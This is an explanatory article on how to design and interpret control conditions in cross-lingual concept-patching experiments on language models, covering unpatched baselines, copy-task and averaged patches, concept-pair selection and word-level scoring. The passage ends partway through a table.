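# Control conditions for concept-patching experiments: copy tasks and unpatched baselines

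## Concept patching and the comparisons it needs

Concept patching is a method for studying how a language model represents the meanings of words. A researcher runs the model on a prompt about one word, saves part of its internal state, and writes that state into a second run on a prompt about a different word. If the second run ends with the first word, something in the saved state must have led the model to it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, devised the cross-lingual version, in which the two prompts also use different languages. They asked whether a multilingual model has one internal representation for both English "cat" and French "chat", or a separate one for each language. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, then tracked the effect across 26 training snapshots of one model, EuroLLM-1.7B, to see when shared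 representations form.

Such a result needs careful interpretation because a model can produce the expected word for other reasons. It can often translate the word correctly without any intervention, or it may copy a word from the prompt. A state taken from another run also reflects the languages, format and task of its original prompt, as well as a meaning. Researchers therefore compare each patched run with other runs that differ from it in a known way.

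### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct breaks into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at every position, so each token has a running state from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running state is the residual stream. In a shortened form of the equation that Dumas and colleagues give, layer $j$ updates the vector $h$ at position $i$ as follows:

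$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\big(H_{\le i}^{(j-1)}\big)$$

Here $f_j$ is the layer's computation, typically attention, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a feed-forward network. The set $H_{\le i}$ contains the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In a word of several tokens, only the last token's state can reflect the whole word, and that state cannot depend on later text. At the end of the prompt, the model converts the top-layer vector into a probability for every possible next token.

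Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activation vectors with vectors from another run, then lets the model finish. The source prompt supplies the vectors, and the researcher alters the run on the target prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends using two similar prompts that differ in some key fact. Patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" varies the landmark and holds the rest constant, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence varies the language. A positive result then concerns only what differs between the two prompts.

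Cross-lingual concept patching deliberately departs from this advice. It changes the concept, the input language and the output language at once, because a representation that languages share should still work when the languages change. This means more differences could explain the result, and the comparison runs have to separate them.

### One patch, step by step

The task is the translation of single words. A prompt has five solved examples and then a line that breaks off where the answer should begin. Körner and colleagues give this one for Spanish to English, where the concept is MILL (capitals stand for a meaning, whatever the language):

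```
Español: "cultura" - English: "culture"
Español: "sentido" - English: "sense"
(three more examples)
Español: "molino" - English: "
```

The examples come without an instruction, so the model has to continue the pattern. The prompt ends with an open quotation mark, so the model next predicts the start of the answer. The pattern can be ambiguous. In a French-English prompt that the same researchers print in full, three of the five examples are spelled the same in both languages ("animal", "base", "cage"), and a model that only copied the word would get those right.

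MILL is the source concept, the meaning that the patch should induce. The target prompt runs from Estonian to French, and its target concept is SKIRT:

```
Eesti: "korporatsioon" - Français: "fraternité"
Eesti: "lambatall" - Français: "agneau"
(three more examples)
Eesti: "seelik" - Français: "
```

Left alone, a capable model continues with "jupe", French for skirt. The aim of the patch is "moulin", French for mill.

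The researchers first run the model on the Spanish-English prompt and save the residual stream at the last token of "molino". They do the same for a Polish-Russian prompt, at the last token of the Polish word for mill. They then average the two sets of vectors layer by layer, which should thin out whatever is peculiar to one language pair. Finally they start the model on the Estonian-French prompt and overwrite its state at the last token of "seelik", from some layer $j$ upward. As a formula:

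$$h_{\rho}^{(\alpha)}(T) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{\text{last}}^{(\alpha)}(S_i) \qquad \text{for every layer } \alpha = j, j+1, \dots, L$$

$T$ is the target prompt, and $\rho$ is the position of the last token of "seelik". $S_1$ to $S_k$ are the source prompts (here $k = 2$), and "last" marks the last token of the word for mill in each. $L$ is the top layer. When $k = 1$, the formula describes a patch from a single source prompt. The model computes everything else in the run as usual.

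The patch is applied to the word, several tokens before the answer, so the inserted information has to travel through attention to affect the answer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) makes this point about a similar patch, applied to the names of countries to change the capital that a model gives. It also gives a reason for overwriting a whole span of layers, which is that later computation suppresses a patch at a single layer of the last token. Dumas and colleagues had a related reason. In Llama 2 7B, the end of the prompt seems to pick up the concept over several layers, about 16 to 20, so they replaced the word's state at every layer from which the concept might be picked up.

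The starting layer is flexible, provided it is not too high. Körner and colleagues start at layer 10, but in preliminary tests the concept still transferred reliably when they started as late as about layer 14. Patching from a higher layer is presumably less reliable because the later tokens have already received the relevant information from "seelik".

The mill and the skirt illustrate the method. In the main experiments, the target output languages are English, Russian and Chinese, and the averaged patches exclude English from their source languages.

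### What the model can produce

After the patch, the answer to the Estonian-French prompt can fall into any of these groups:

- "moulin", the source concept in the target language, which counts as success.
- "jupe", the target concept in the target language, the same answer as without the patch.
- A word in one of the source languages. It may express the source concept (English "mill") or the target concept (English "skirt").
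- "seelik", a copy of the input word.
- Something else, from a near miss to an unrelated word or gibberish.

A patched model may answer in a source language. Dumas and colleagues began with a different patch, applied at the last token of the entire prompt and at one layer at a time, from a German-Italian prompt for BOOK to a French-Chinese prompt for LEMON. From earlier to later layers, Llama 2 7B favoured the Chinese word for lemon, then Italian "limone" (lemon), then Italian "libro" (book). The patch transferred the output language at earlier layers than the concept, and it never produced the Chinese word for book. They needed that answer, so they moved the patch to the word being translated.

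Copying a word is weak evidence that a model is processing the concept behind it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared copying prompts with translation prompts and with cloze prompts, where the model fills a gap in a text. They point out that a model can copy a word by reproducing a form already in the context, whereas a cloze prompt requires the model to retrieve the concept and find a word for it.

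The last group on the list is broad, and exact-match scoring hides most of the differences within it. Native speakers sorted the outputs for Körner and colleagues into categories that included related words ("dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor"), words in the wrong language ("cultura" for "culture") and plain errors ("sheep" for "aunt"). A patch that yields "dress" for "skirt" has clearly transferred something, but exact matching counts it as a failure, just as it does "sheep" for "aunt".

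### Three questions about a patched output

Comparing the patched run with the unpatched target run, which uses the same Estonian-French prompt for SKIRT without intervention, shows whether the output changed at all. Lincroft and colleagues therefore describe a patching experiment as three passes through the model, one on the source prompt, one on the unpatched target prompt, and one on the target prompt with the patch. If "jupe" changes to "moulin", the patch had an effect. The two concepts must not share words, or a single answer could count for both, so the cross-lingual studies select concept pairs that meet this condition.

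The unpatched baseline shows whether the patched model does as well as it could have done unaided. It measures the model's ordinary translation of the source concept in the target language pair. In the example, the researchers would give the model the Estonian word for mill, "veski", and check whether it outputs "moulin". Suppose a patch induces the right word for 40 per cent of concepts. That is a poor result if the model translates 90 per cent of the same words correctly on its own, but about as good as can be expected if it translates only 40 per cent.

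Both of these runs are unpatched, and the literature does not always distinguish them clearly. In their appendix, Körner and colleagues describe the baseline as the target prompt run without intervention. However, the example below that description contains the source concept, French "rideau" (curtain), while the target concept is TRIUMPH. In the main text, they state unambiguously that the baseline is the vanilla translation of the source concept.

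In concept patching, a baseline of this kind is only a rough upper limit, though researchers often treat it as the best score the set-up allows. The unpatched model has to process the meaning of "veski" before it can translate the word, and the patch skips that step by supplying a state from the middle of the process. A patched run can therefore score higher than the baseline even though the model's French has not improved.

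The hardest of the three questions is whether the content of the patch caused the change, and neither unpatched run is enough to answer it. Qian and Scherrer (2026) describe this difficulty in *Language Defaults Before Content*, for a related experiment where they write the state from a successful translation into a failing one. If the translation improves, the inserted state may have supplied the content of the sentence or only a content-free signal about how to carry out the task. Varying the source of the patch can distinguish between these explanations.

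A mismatched patch comes from a prompt with different content. Qian and Scherrer build theirs from a different sentence, from the average over all sentences, and from the difference between the average successful state and the average failing one. If such a patch helps as much as the right one, the content did not cause the improvement. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applies the same standard to attention heads, which move information between positions within a layer. A patch must redirect the answer more than matched controls do, and differing from the unpatched run is not enough. Concept patching has some protection against false positives, since a random state is unlikely to produce "moulin" in particular. The protection is weaker for small gains over the baseline, which might come from any disturbance that makes the model copy less or answer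 more often in the right language.

The remaining patches keep the source concept and change the languages around it. A copy-task patch comes from a prompt in the translation format with English on both sides, so the model only has to repeat "mill". Because the source run involves no translation, a French answer cannot be a translation that the source run had already made. The test is less demanding when the target output language is also English, because the right answer is then the word in the source prompt.

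In a same-pair patch, the source and target prompts both translate from Estonian to French and differ only in the words being translated. The unpatched baseline uses the same source prompt, but lets the model run it through to an answer. For the patch, the researcher takes the state at "veski" and moves it into the target prompt. Any gap between the two scores is therefore due to the move itself. An averaged patch draws on several language pairs, none of them the target pair, so its success is hard to attribute to a state tied to one particular pair.

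Experimenters divide such comparisons into positive and negative controls. In a positive control, the effect should appear if the method works, so its absence points to a fault in the procedure. The effect should be absent in a negative control, such as the mismatched patch. The copy-task patch can serve as a positive control. Körner and colleagues chose it because they reasoned that English dominates the training data and the model should have well-defined states for English words.

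A positive control supports conclusions only about similar conditions. Quirke tested the method on a function vector, an average internal state that represents a task. Inserting it into a prompt that did not specify the task raised one Qwen model's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but when the prompt named the opposite task, the rate stayed at zero. Concept patching resembles the second, harder case because the word for skirt remains in the text of the target prompt.

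The table lists the conditions for the MILL and SKIRT example, with Körner and colleagues' labels in brackets where available.

| Condition | Run in the example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched target run | Estonian-French prompt for SKIRT, no patch | The model would have given this answer anyway |
| Unpatched baseline (src_unpatched) | Estonian-French prompt for MILL, no patch | The score reflects how well the model translates these words, with or without a patch |
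| Copy-task patch (en_en) | State for MILL from an English-English prompt | The patch delivers a translation that the source run had already made |
| Same-pair patch (tgt) | State for MILL from an Estonian-French prompt | A shortfall comes from the change of languages and not from the act of patching |
| Averaged patch (seen) | Mean state for MILL from several other language pairs | The patch works through features of one language pair |
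| Mismatched patch | State from a prompt about something other than MILL | Any inserted state would have had this effect |

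## Choosing concept pairs, languages and a score

The French word "moulin" in a model's output is evidence that the patch worked only if the model would not have written it without the patch. Researchers mostly ensure this before patching, by choosing suitable words, languages and a scoring rule.

### The material

Körner and colleagues took their words from Multi-SimLex, a set of 1,888 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, with human translations in 13 languages. They used it only as a multilingual dictionary, ignoring the ratings and original pairings, and got 2,147 concepts in the 11 languages they needed. They kept only nouns, because other word classes may behave differently, and chose 256 pairs of source and target concepts. The pairs contain 398 distinct concepts because some appear more than once.

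EuroLLM-1.7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens. For the first 90 per cent of training, English made up half the data, French and Spanish about 6 per cent each, Chinese 3 to 4, Russian and Polish 2 to 3, and Estonian and Finnish about 1. Swahili, Welsh and Cantonese were absent from the training data, though the model translates Cantonese fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. The researchers used the same 256 pairs at all 26 training checkpoints, so a rise in the score over training reflects changes in the model rather than in the vocabulary tested. Each answer is worth 0.4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin of error around a score of 50 per cent is about 6 points either way.

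### Which concepts can form a pair

The algorithm Dumas and colleagues published for building pairs starts from 200 "picturable" words on a Basic English list and looks up their translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. It then forms every combination of a source word and a target word, shuffles the combinations, and works through them until 200 have passed two checks.

The first check is that the two prompts ask for different concepts. If both asked for LEMON, the model would produce the Chinese word for lemon with or without the patch.

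The second check is for token collisions. The researchers score only the first token of an answer, and for CAT in German they accept the fragment "Kat" as well as the whole word "Katze". But "Kat" could also be the start of "Katalog", so if the pair were CAT and CATALOGUE, a high probability for "Kat" could mean either concept. The check also covers collisions between languages, because the experiment tracks the language of the answer. "Table" is both an English and a French word, so it could not show which language the model was answering in.

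Shuffling the pairs helps prevent a few source words from dominating the sample. In dictionary order, every pair containing the first source word might come before any pair containing the second, so a handful of source words could fill all 200 places. Even with shuffling, the 200 pairs in the German-Italian to French-Chinese experiment contained only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Each concept therefore appears about five times on average, and the pairs provide less independent evidence than 200 pairs with no repeated concepts would.

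Körner and colleagues compare whole words, and call two concepts compatible if their translations, pooled across all the languages, have no word in common. The check has to cross languages because of homographs, words spelled like an unrelated word in another language. French "coin" (corner) is one, and EuroLLM wrongly copies it when translating from French to English. If the source concept were COIN and the target concept CORNER, that copy would look like a successful patch. The rule excludes this pair because "coin" is among the translations of both concepts. It also excludes WIFE and WOMAN if the French entry for both is "femme".

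A dictionary check cannot detect the model's own translation mistakes, however. Without a patch, EuroLLM translates "pécheur" (sinner) as "fisherman", presumably because "pêcheur" means fisherman. A pair with FISHERMAN as source concept and SINNER as target concept could pass the check, since the French words differ by an accent, but the model would then produce the source concept even without a patch.

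### Which languages go on each side

Körner and colleagues use English, Russian and Chinese, which have different scripts, as target output languages. They pair each with eight input languages, including Swahili as an example of a language outside the training data.

The researchers choose the source languages for an averaged patch by starting with nine languages (all except Swahili and Welsh) and removing English and both languages of the target pair. For fr-en (French to English), this leaves Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. These seven languages make 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs, such as Finnish-Polish and Polish-Spanish. For fr-zh (French to Chinese), six languages remain, which make 30 pairs.

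Each exclusion rules out a different explanation for a correct answer. If the target is fr-zh and a source prompt also translates into Chinese, the state at the source word might already contain part of the Chinese answer, and the patch would only copy it into the target prompt. If a source prompt had French input, the patch would in effect replace one French word with another. The model could then translate the new word using processing specific to French, so a correct answer would not show that other languages share the representation.

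English is neither the input nor the output language of fr-zh, so it presumably must be excluded because of its large role in training. For most of training, the translated texts in the data were mainly aligned with English. Spanish and Chinese might each be well connected to English without sharing much with each other, and a patch that included English could succeed through those connections.

The exclusions apply only to the prompts, so the model may still use an excluded language internally. When Bayazit and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 2 7B during translation between two non-English languages, they often found considerable probability on English words. Cantonese is also a problem for Chinese targets, because it remains a source language and some nouns are written the same way in Cantonese and Mandarin. Cantonese is the input language in five of the 30 source pairs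 for fr-zh and the output language in five, so a few source prompts may contain the exact word that the patch should induce or have it as their correct answer. Averaging reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Dumas and colleagues were less strict. The source prompts for their averaged patch used German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and the target prompt was for translation from French to Chinese. The Chinese word for the source concept therefore appeared in one of the source prompts.

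### Keeping the solved examples apart

Körner and colleagues changed the earlier study's code so that the source and target prompts never share any of their five solved examples. In the fr-en case they print, the target prompt has the words for august, animal, criticism, base and cage, while the source prompts have those for pollution, depression, structure, action and bone. The state at the last word already contains information from the examples before it. If both prompts used the same examples, the inserted state might fit the target prompt better because of them, and some of the patch's success could come from this overlap.

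The source prompts use the same five concepts in every language pair, so a copy-task patch and an averaged patch differ in their languages, and neither has easier examples than the other.

The source concept must also stay out of the target prompt's examples, because models sometimes copy from them. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size from scratch and recorded its answers to word-translation prompts. Early in training, copies of the solved examples rose to 33.6 per cent of all outputs. If "moulin" were already an answer in the Estonian-French prompt, a copy of it would look just like a successful patch.

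### First token or whole word

Dumas and colleagues measure the probability that the model assigns to a concept $C$ in language $\ell$. They collect the words that express the concept, list the tokens that can begin those words, and add up the probabilities of these tokens:

$$P(C^{\ell}) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{START}(C^{\ell})} P(\text{next token} = t)$$

For SHOP in French, the accepted words include "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce". If the model gives their first tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is their sum, 0.9. This score can be computed without generating text, and it captures partial effects. For example, a patch may raise the probability of "moulin" from almost zero to 0.3 while "jupe" remains the most likely answer. The summed probability would increase, but a score based on the final answer would not change.

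The choice of score can change the apparent result of a patching experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two scores for the same patches in a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL. The scores were the probability of the answer and the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers. The last token of the subject looked more important under probability than under logit difference.

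First-token scores are still in use. Bayazit and colleagues sum over the same kind of set and add variants with a leading space. They also keep words whose English and target-language forms begin with the same token, so that token's probability can count towards both languages.

The weakness of first-token scoring is that different words can begin with the same token. Suppose the source concept is ORGAN and the patched model gives the token "organ" a probability of 0.8, but then completes it as "organizer". The score is 0.8 even though the answer is wrong. Körner, Matveev and colleagues report a real case in which a model, asked for the French of German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), copied the fragment "irr" and continued to "irréparable". The right answer was "erroné", so a first-token score would have detected this error. If the right answer had also begun with "irr", the score would have counted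 the copied fragment as correct.

Körner and colleagues therefore score the whole word. They let the model generate five tokens, cut the output at the first quotation mark, and compare the result with the expected word:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the source concept in the target output language, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, and $N$ is 256. The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In practice, an answer that begins with the expected word also counts, so "absence of desire" passes when the expected word is "absence". The comparison has to match whole words, or "organizer" would again pass for "organ". Five tokens may be too few for some words. Körner, Matveev and colleagues allowed 16, the length of the longest valid translation in their data.

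The score also determines which pairs are usable. A first-token score can't distinguish ORGAN from ORGANIZER, but a whole-word score can. According to Körner, Matveev and colleagues, earlier work had largely kept to simple, frequent nouns partly because it needed unique first tokens.

### Synonyms

Whole-word scoring has the opposite weakness when it accepts only one answer, because it can mark correct translations as wrong. Multi-SimLex gives "femme" as the French for "wife", so the model gets no credit for translating it as "woman". It also gets no credit for translating "balustrade" as "balustrade", which is also an English word, because the expected answer is "rail".

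Such errors lower both the patched score and the unpatched baseline, but not necessarily by the same amount. For example, if a patch changes the answer from "woman" to "wife", the score rises even though both are correct translations of "femme".

An obvious remedy is to accept synonyms. This worked for Dumas and colleagues because their words were concrete and common, and BabelNet had several good translations for many of them. They took their prompt format from an earlier study that had used translations from GPT-4, and they considered the longer BabelNet lists an improvement.

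Körner and colleagues tried the same expansion and rejected it. Their concepts include abstract and rare ones such as "afterworld" and "acetylcholine", and the word lists were too broad even after filtering by quality and word class. For "acid", BabelNet added many street names for the drug LSD. Accepting such words would count answers unrelated to the intended meaning as correct, and automatic filters had trouble removing them, especially in Welsh and Swahili, where dictionaries and language tools are worse. The longer lists also overlapped more often, and since one shared word in any language rules out a pair, very few compatible pairs would have remained. The researchers kept the single reference word and had native speakers label the outputs by hand.

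Körner, Matveev and colleagues later built a separate list of valid translations for each language pair. They gathered candidates from machine translation systems and dictionaries, had a language model discard unsuitable ones, and checked the rest by hand. The lists cover 100 test concepts, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For English "dance", both the German verb "tanzen" and the noun "Tanz" are correct. The method takes more work, and they expect it to miss some valid translations. Nobody has yet used the lists to score a concept patch, but they offer an alternative to a single reference word or an unfiltered dictionary.

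### The expected floor

With these precautions, the unpatched target run should score near zero for the source concept. Its usual answer, "jupe", scores zero, and the model is very unlikely to output "moulin" by chance from its entire vocabulary. A first-token score may be slightly above zero because the model spreads a little probability over many tokens.

Chance accuracy is higher in a multiple-choice test. Qian and Scherrer patched a model on reading questions with four options, selecting questions that it answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Unpatched accuracy was 0.87 in the first language and 0.10 in the second, rather than the 1 and 0 that this selection suggests. Random guessing gives 0.25, so a patch that merely scrambled the model's choice could raise accuracy from 0.10 to about 0.25 without supplying any information about the right answer.

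Patches that start too late give a rough check on the floor, which is the source concept's score without a patch. In Dumas and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B, patches at the translated word led the model to output the source concept in Chinese when they started at layers 0 to 15. When they started at layer 16 or later, the model went back to the target concept. These later patches have little influence on the answer, so the source concept's score should be close to the floor.

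The direct check is to run every target prompt without a patch and score the answers for the source concept. A pair such as FISHERMAN and SINNER would then score as a success without a patch, and the researcher could remove it. If 5 of 256 pairs behaved this way, they would add about 2 percentage points to the patched score that the patch had not caused.

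## The unpatched translation of the source concept

A patch has had an effect if it induces the source concept at a rate above the floor. To judge the size of the effect, researchers compare the patched score with the unpatched baseline, which is the model's ordinary translation of the same concepts, scored by the same rule.

### The baseline prompt

Körner and colleagues print the prompts for one French-English case, where the source concept is CURTAIN and the target concept is TRIUMPH. The baseline prompt is this:

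```
Français: "pollution" - English: "pollution"
(three more examples)
Français: "os" - English: "bone"
Français: "rideau" - English: "
```

The right answer in the unpatched run is "curtain", which also counts as a success when a patch for CURTAIN goes into the prompt for "triomphe". Both runs are therefore scored against the same translation, even if the dictionary gives an odd one.

The baseline's output language must match the target prompt's because the patched run has to answer in that language. For example, a model might translate 40 per cent of nouns correctly from Finnish to Polish and 90 per cent from French to English, while a patch from Finnish-Polish prompts induces the right English word for 60 per cent of concepts. The patch has fallen short, since the model can produce the English word for far more than 60 per cent of the concepts. Comparing the result with the Finnish-Polish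 score would make it look like a large gain.

The case for matching the input language is weaker, because the word "rideau" never appears in the patched run. The last line of that prompt contains "triomphe", and the patch overwrites the state at that word. Keeping the input in French leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the language labels and the language of the solved examples. However, it makes the baseline depend on the model's ability to translate "rideau", which the patched run does not require.

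The two runs also have different solved examples, which is a small mismatch. Four of the five French words in the baseline prompt are spelled like their English translations, apart from an accent, compared with three in the target prompt. EuroLLM tends to copy, especially early in training, so the baseline examples might lead it to copy slightly more. Rerunning the baseline with the target prompt's examples would show whether this matters.

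### Net improvement

Net improvement is the patched accuracy minus the unpatched accuracy:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{patched}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unpatched}}$$

Körner and colleagues plot it in percentage points for 24 target language pairs across the training checkpoints. They cap the plotted values at 35 points in either direction, so a gain of 50 points looks the same as a gain of 35.

A negative value means that the model produces fewer of the source concepts with the patch than by ordinary translation. The patch can still have worked. If the baseline is 90 per cent, the patched score is 80 per cent and the floor is near zero, net improvement is −10 points, but the patch has induced the right word in most cases.

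Net improvement should be near zero if the inserted state works as well as the word itself. But it could also be near zero at an early checkpoint where the model can barely translate, because both scores could be zero. The difference is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores.

A positive value means that the model does better with the patch than in ordinary translation. This is often because the patched model no longer has to process a difficult input word. Averaging may also remove noise from the state, and in some cases the model merely uses a different sense of an ambiguous word.

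The baseline also helps to interpret failures. EuroLLM largely fails to translate into Welsh. If a patch did not induce the Welsh word for mill, the model might lack a shared representation of MILL, or it might have one but not know the Welsh word. The output would look the same in both cases, so the failure would be weak evidence of how the model represents the concept. Rare concepts such as AFTERWORLD can cause the same difficulty even in a language the model knows well.

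A failed patch can still be informative when the baseline is low. EuroLLM also largely fails to translate from Swahili to English, but mostly because it handles Swahili poorly. It can produce the English words, so a good patch should work.

### How a patched run can beat the baseline

Because the patch spares the model the work of recognising the input word, the patched score can exceed the baseline. A simplified calculation shows by how much. Let $r$ be the share of input words that the model reads correctly, and $w$ the share of concepts that it can then express in the output language. Let $q$ be the share of patches that deliver the right concept. If reading and writing errors are independent, then:

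$$\text{Acc}_{\text{unpatched}} = r\,w \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{patched}} = q\,w \qquad \Delta = (q - r)\,w$$

Suppose the model reads 60 per cent of Estonian nouns correctly, can write the English word for 90 per cent of concepts, and receives the right concept from 80 per cent of patches. The unpatched baseline is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, and the patched score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Patching raises the score by 18 percentage points, although the model's ability to write the English words is the same in both runs.

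If the input language is French instead of Estonian, and the model reads 95 per cent of French nouns correctly, the baseline rises to about 86 per cent. The patched score stays at 72, so the net improvement is about −14 points. The same patch can therefore look helpful in one language pair and harmful in another because the model reads one input language better.

### Results in EuroLLM

For most target language pairs, averaged patches matched or beat the unpatched baseline across the checkpoints. Körner and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that EuroLLM forms shared concept representations early in training. Even matching the baseline is informative, because if the model kept a separate representation of each concept for each language, states from other languages should have been much less useful than the input word.

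In ordinary, unpatched translation, accuracy rose with a language's share of the training data, and the model did poorly with Swahili and Welsh. Patching removed most of these differences between input languages, as expected from the calculation above. However, Swahili-English accuracy still fluctuated much more from checkpoint to checkpoint than accuracy in other pairs, perhaps because the patched prompt still contains Swahili examples.

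A large gain for a weak input language therefore mostly reflects the baseline. It shows that the model can produce English words from states it formed while reading other languages. It is little evidence of how the model represents words in the weak language, because the source prompts for that pair exclude that language.

Gains were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. Körner and colleagues suggest that this order reflects how closely each output language is connected to the shared representations. It might also reflect the model's vocabulary in each language. If the model in the invented example could write the right word for only 60 per cent of concepts in Russian, the same patch would raise its score from 36 to 48 per cent, a gain of 12 points compared with 18 in English.

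Scoring could also explain part of the smaller gain in Russian. Native speakers who labelled the patched outputs found that words in a slightly wrong grammatical form made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, which has many word endings. Exact matching counts these words as failures. The annotators labelled only patched outputs, so it is unclear whether ordinary Russian translations contain as many of these errors. If they contain fewer, grammatical errors account for part of the smaller gain.

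Averages over all words hide a difference between common and rare ones. For English output, Körner and colleagues sorted the words by frequency and tracked how the model translated each one over training. The model translated the most frequent words correctly from early on, with or without the patch. Patched translations were wrong more often for less frequent words, while frequency mattered far less in ordinary translation. When the input language was French or Spanish, the patch produced more errors than the baseline on the rarest concepts. The researchers attribute this to the model's strong French and Spanish and to poor alignment between languages for rare concepts. A small positive score for French-English can therefore include losses on rare words.

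### The baseline over the course of training

Net improvement can rise or fall during training because patched accuracy changes or because the baseline does. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the data included texts translated among many languages, and ordinary translation improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Net improvement could shrink in this phase while patched accuracy continued to rise.

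In Apertus 8B, another multilingual model, averaged patches already worked at the first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. Ordinary translation was also nearly flat for most input languages. That first checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, compared with roughly 48 billion for EuroLLM's. Apertus had already learned to translate these words by then, so its checkpoints start too late to show when the shared representations formed. Without the baseline, the flat patching curve might suggest that shared representations need hardly any training.

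Körner and colleagues also used net improvement to check their choice of layer. They tracked it over training for patches starting at several layers and correlated each curve with the one for layer 10. With English output, the correlations for layer 14 ranged from 0.92 to 1.00. For layer 16, they dropped to about zero with Spanish, French or Chinese input but stayed at 0.91 with Swahili.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because every curve subtracts the same baseline. When the baseline rises, it pushes all the curves down together, even if the patched scores are unrelated. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a patch with a third of another's gain at every checkpoint would still correlate perfectly with it. The high value for Swahili at layer 16 is therefore weak evidence that the patch still works there. Patched accuracy would be a more direct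 check.

### English input as a stricter comparison

The model's weak Estonian lowers the Estonian-Chinese baseline, which makes it easier to beat. A stricter comparison uses the input language the model reads best. Körner and colleagues therefore add the unpatched English-Chinese score to their Spanish-Chinese plot, and the unpatched English-Russian score to their Finnish-Russian and Chinese-Russian plots.

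They found that these scores were an upper bound on patched accuracy in Chinese and Russian. Patching could raise the model's accuracy above its ordinary Spanish-Chinese score, but not above its English-Chinese score. In the earlier notation, $r$ is close to 1 for English, so the English-Chinese score is close to $w$, the share of concepts that the model can express in Chinese. A patched score of $qw$ cannot exceed $w$, however good the patch is.

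This supports the simplest explanation of the gains for Chinese and Russian, that the patch replaces a word the model reads poorly with a well-formed concept. Nothing in the scores suggests that patching also helps the model write in either language.

The bound was observed in one model and is not a mathematical limit. A patch could beat the English-Chinese score if the model misread some English words and the average of other languages corrected them. This is quite plausible for ambiguous words such as English "bank", which has two common meanings that many languages express with separate words.

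The English-input score can also help explain why gains were smaller in Russian than in Chinese. If patched accuracy reaches 90 per cent of the English-input score in both languages, the smaller Russian gain probably comes from a smaller vocabulary or grammar. If patched accuracy reaches 90 per cent of that score in Chinese but 60 per cent in Russian, the inserted states are harder to turn into Russian words, as the researchers' hypothesis would predict.

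The comparison has no direct equivalent when the output language is English, because English-English is a copying task. French-English or Spanish-English could serve as a rough substitute, since EuroLLM's training data contains more French and Spanish than any other language except English.

### Reference levels in other patching studies

Dumas and colleagues' first experiment patches from German-Italian source prompts into French-Chinese target prompts. Their plots include two horizontal lines, which show the model's mean accuracy on the source prompts and on the target prompts. If the source concept is BOOK and the target concept is LEMON, the first line shows how well the model translates BOOK into Italian, and the second shows how well it translates LEMON into Chinese. Both lines suit this experiment because the patched model gave both of these answers at some layers.

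Neither line is the unpatched baseline in Körner and colleagues' sense, which would be the accuracy of translating BOOK from French to Chinese. That baseline would have been useful in the later experiment, where patches at the translated word did produce the Chinese word for book. Dumas and colleagues describe no reference lines for that experiment's plot. They report that averaging improved translation, but the plot compares an averaged patch with a patch from a single source prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model did better than it would have without a patch. The French-Chinese line from the first experiment is a reasonable substitute for the missing baseline, because the source and target concepts come from the same list of simple words.

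They did use an equivalent of the unpatched baseline when they asked models to define concepts. In these experiments, a patch inserts a concept into a prompt for the definition of another word, and the model writes a definition in the target language. One comparison was the definition the model wrote when prompted directly with the source word in that language. They scored each definition by its similarity to dictionary definitions, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the patched definitions scored at least as well as the directly prompted ones.

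*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* uses a much weaker criterion. A patch for a country counts as successful if it raises the log-probability of that country's capital at all, compared with the unpatched target run. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would be enough, even if the model still answered with a different city. Chance is 50 per cent on this measure, because a meaningless disturbance should raise the probability about as often as it lowers it. A high success rate shows that patching tends to make the correct capital more likely, but not that the model can use the patch to answer correctly.

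Qian and Scherrer keep a sentence only if the unpatched model translates it well in one language direction and poorly in another, with the two thresholds at least 0.10 apart on an automatic quality score. Some of their comparisons share an output language, such as Kashmiri-English and Hindi-English. In these cases the model can already express the sentence in English, so a failed patch cannot be due to a lack of English. Since both prompts contain the same sentence, the unpatched run of the failing prompt serves as both the unpatched target run and the unpatched baseline.

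### Gains and losses behind the same net figure

In a hypothetical test of 256 concepts, a model translates 154 correctly without a patch (60.2 per cent) and 164 with one (64.1 per cent), a net improvement of 3.9 percentage points. The patch could have produced this improvement by correcting 20 wrong answers and spoiling 10 right ones, or by correcting 70 and spoiling 60.

| | 20 gained, 10 lost | 70 gained, 60 lost |
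|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 144 | 94 |
| Right only with the patch | 20 | 70 |
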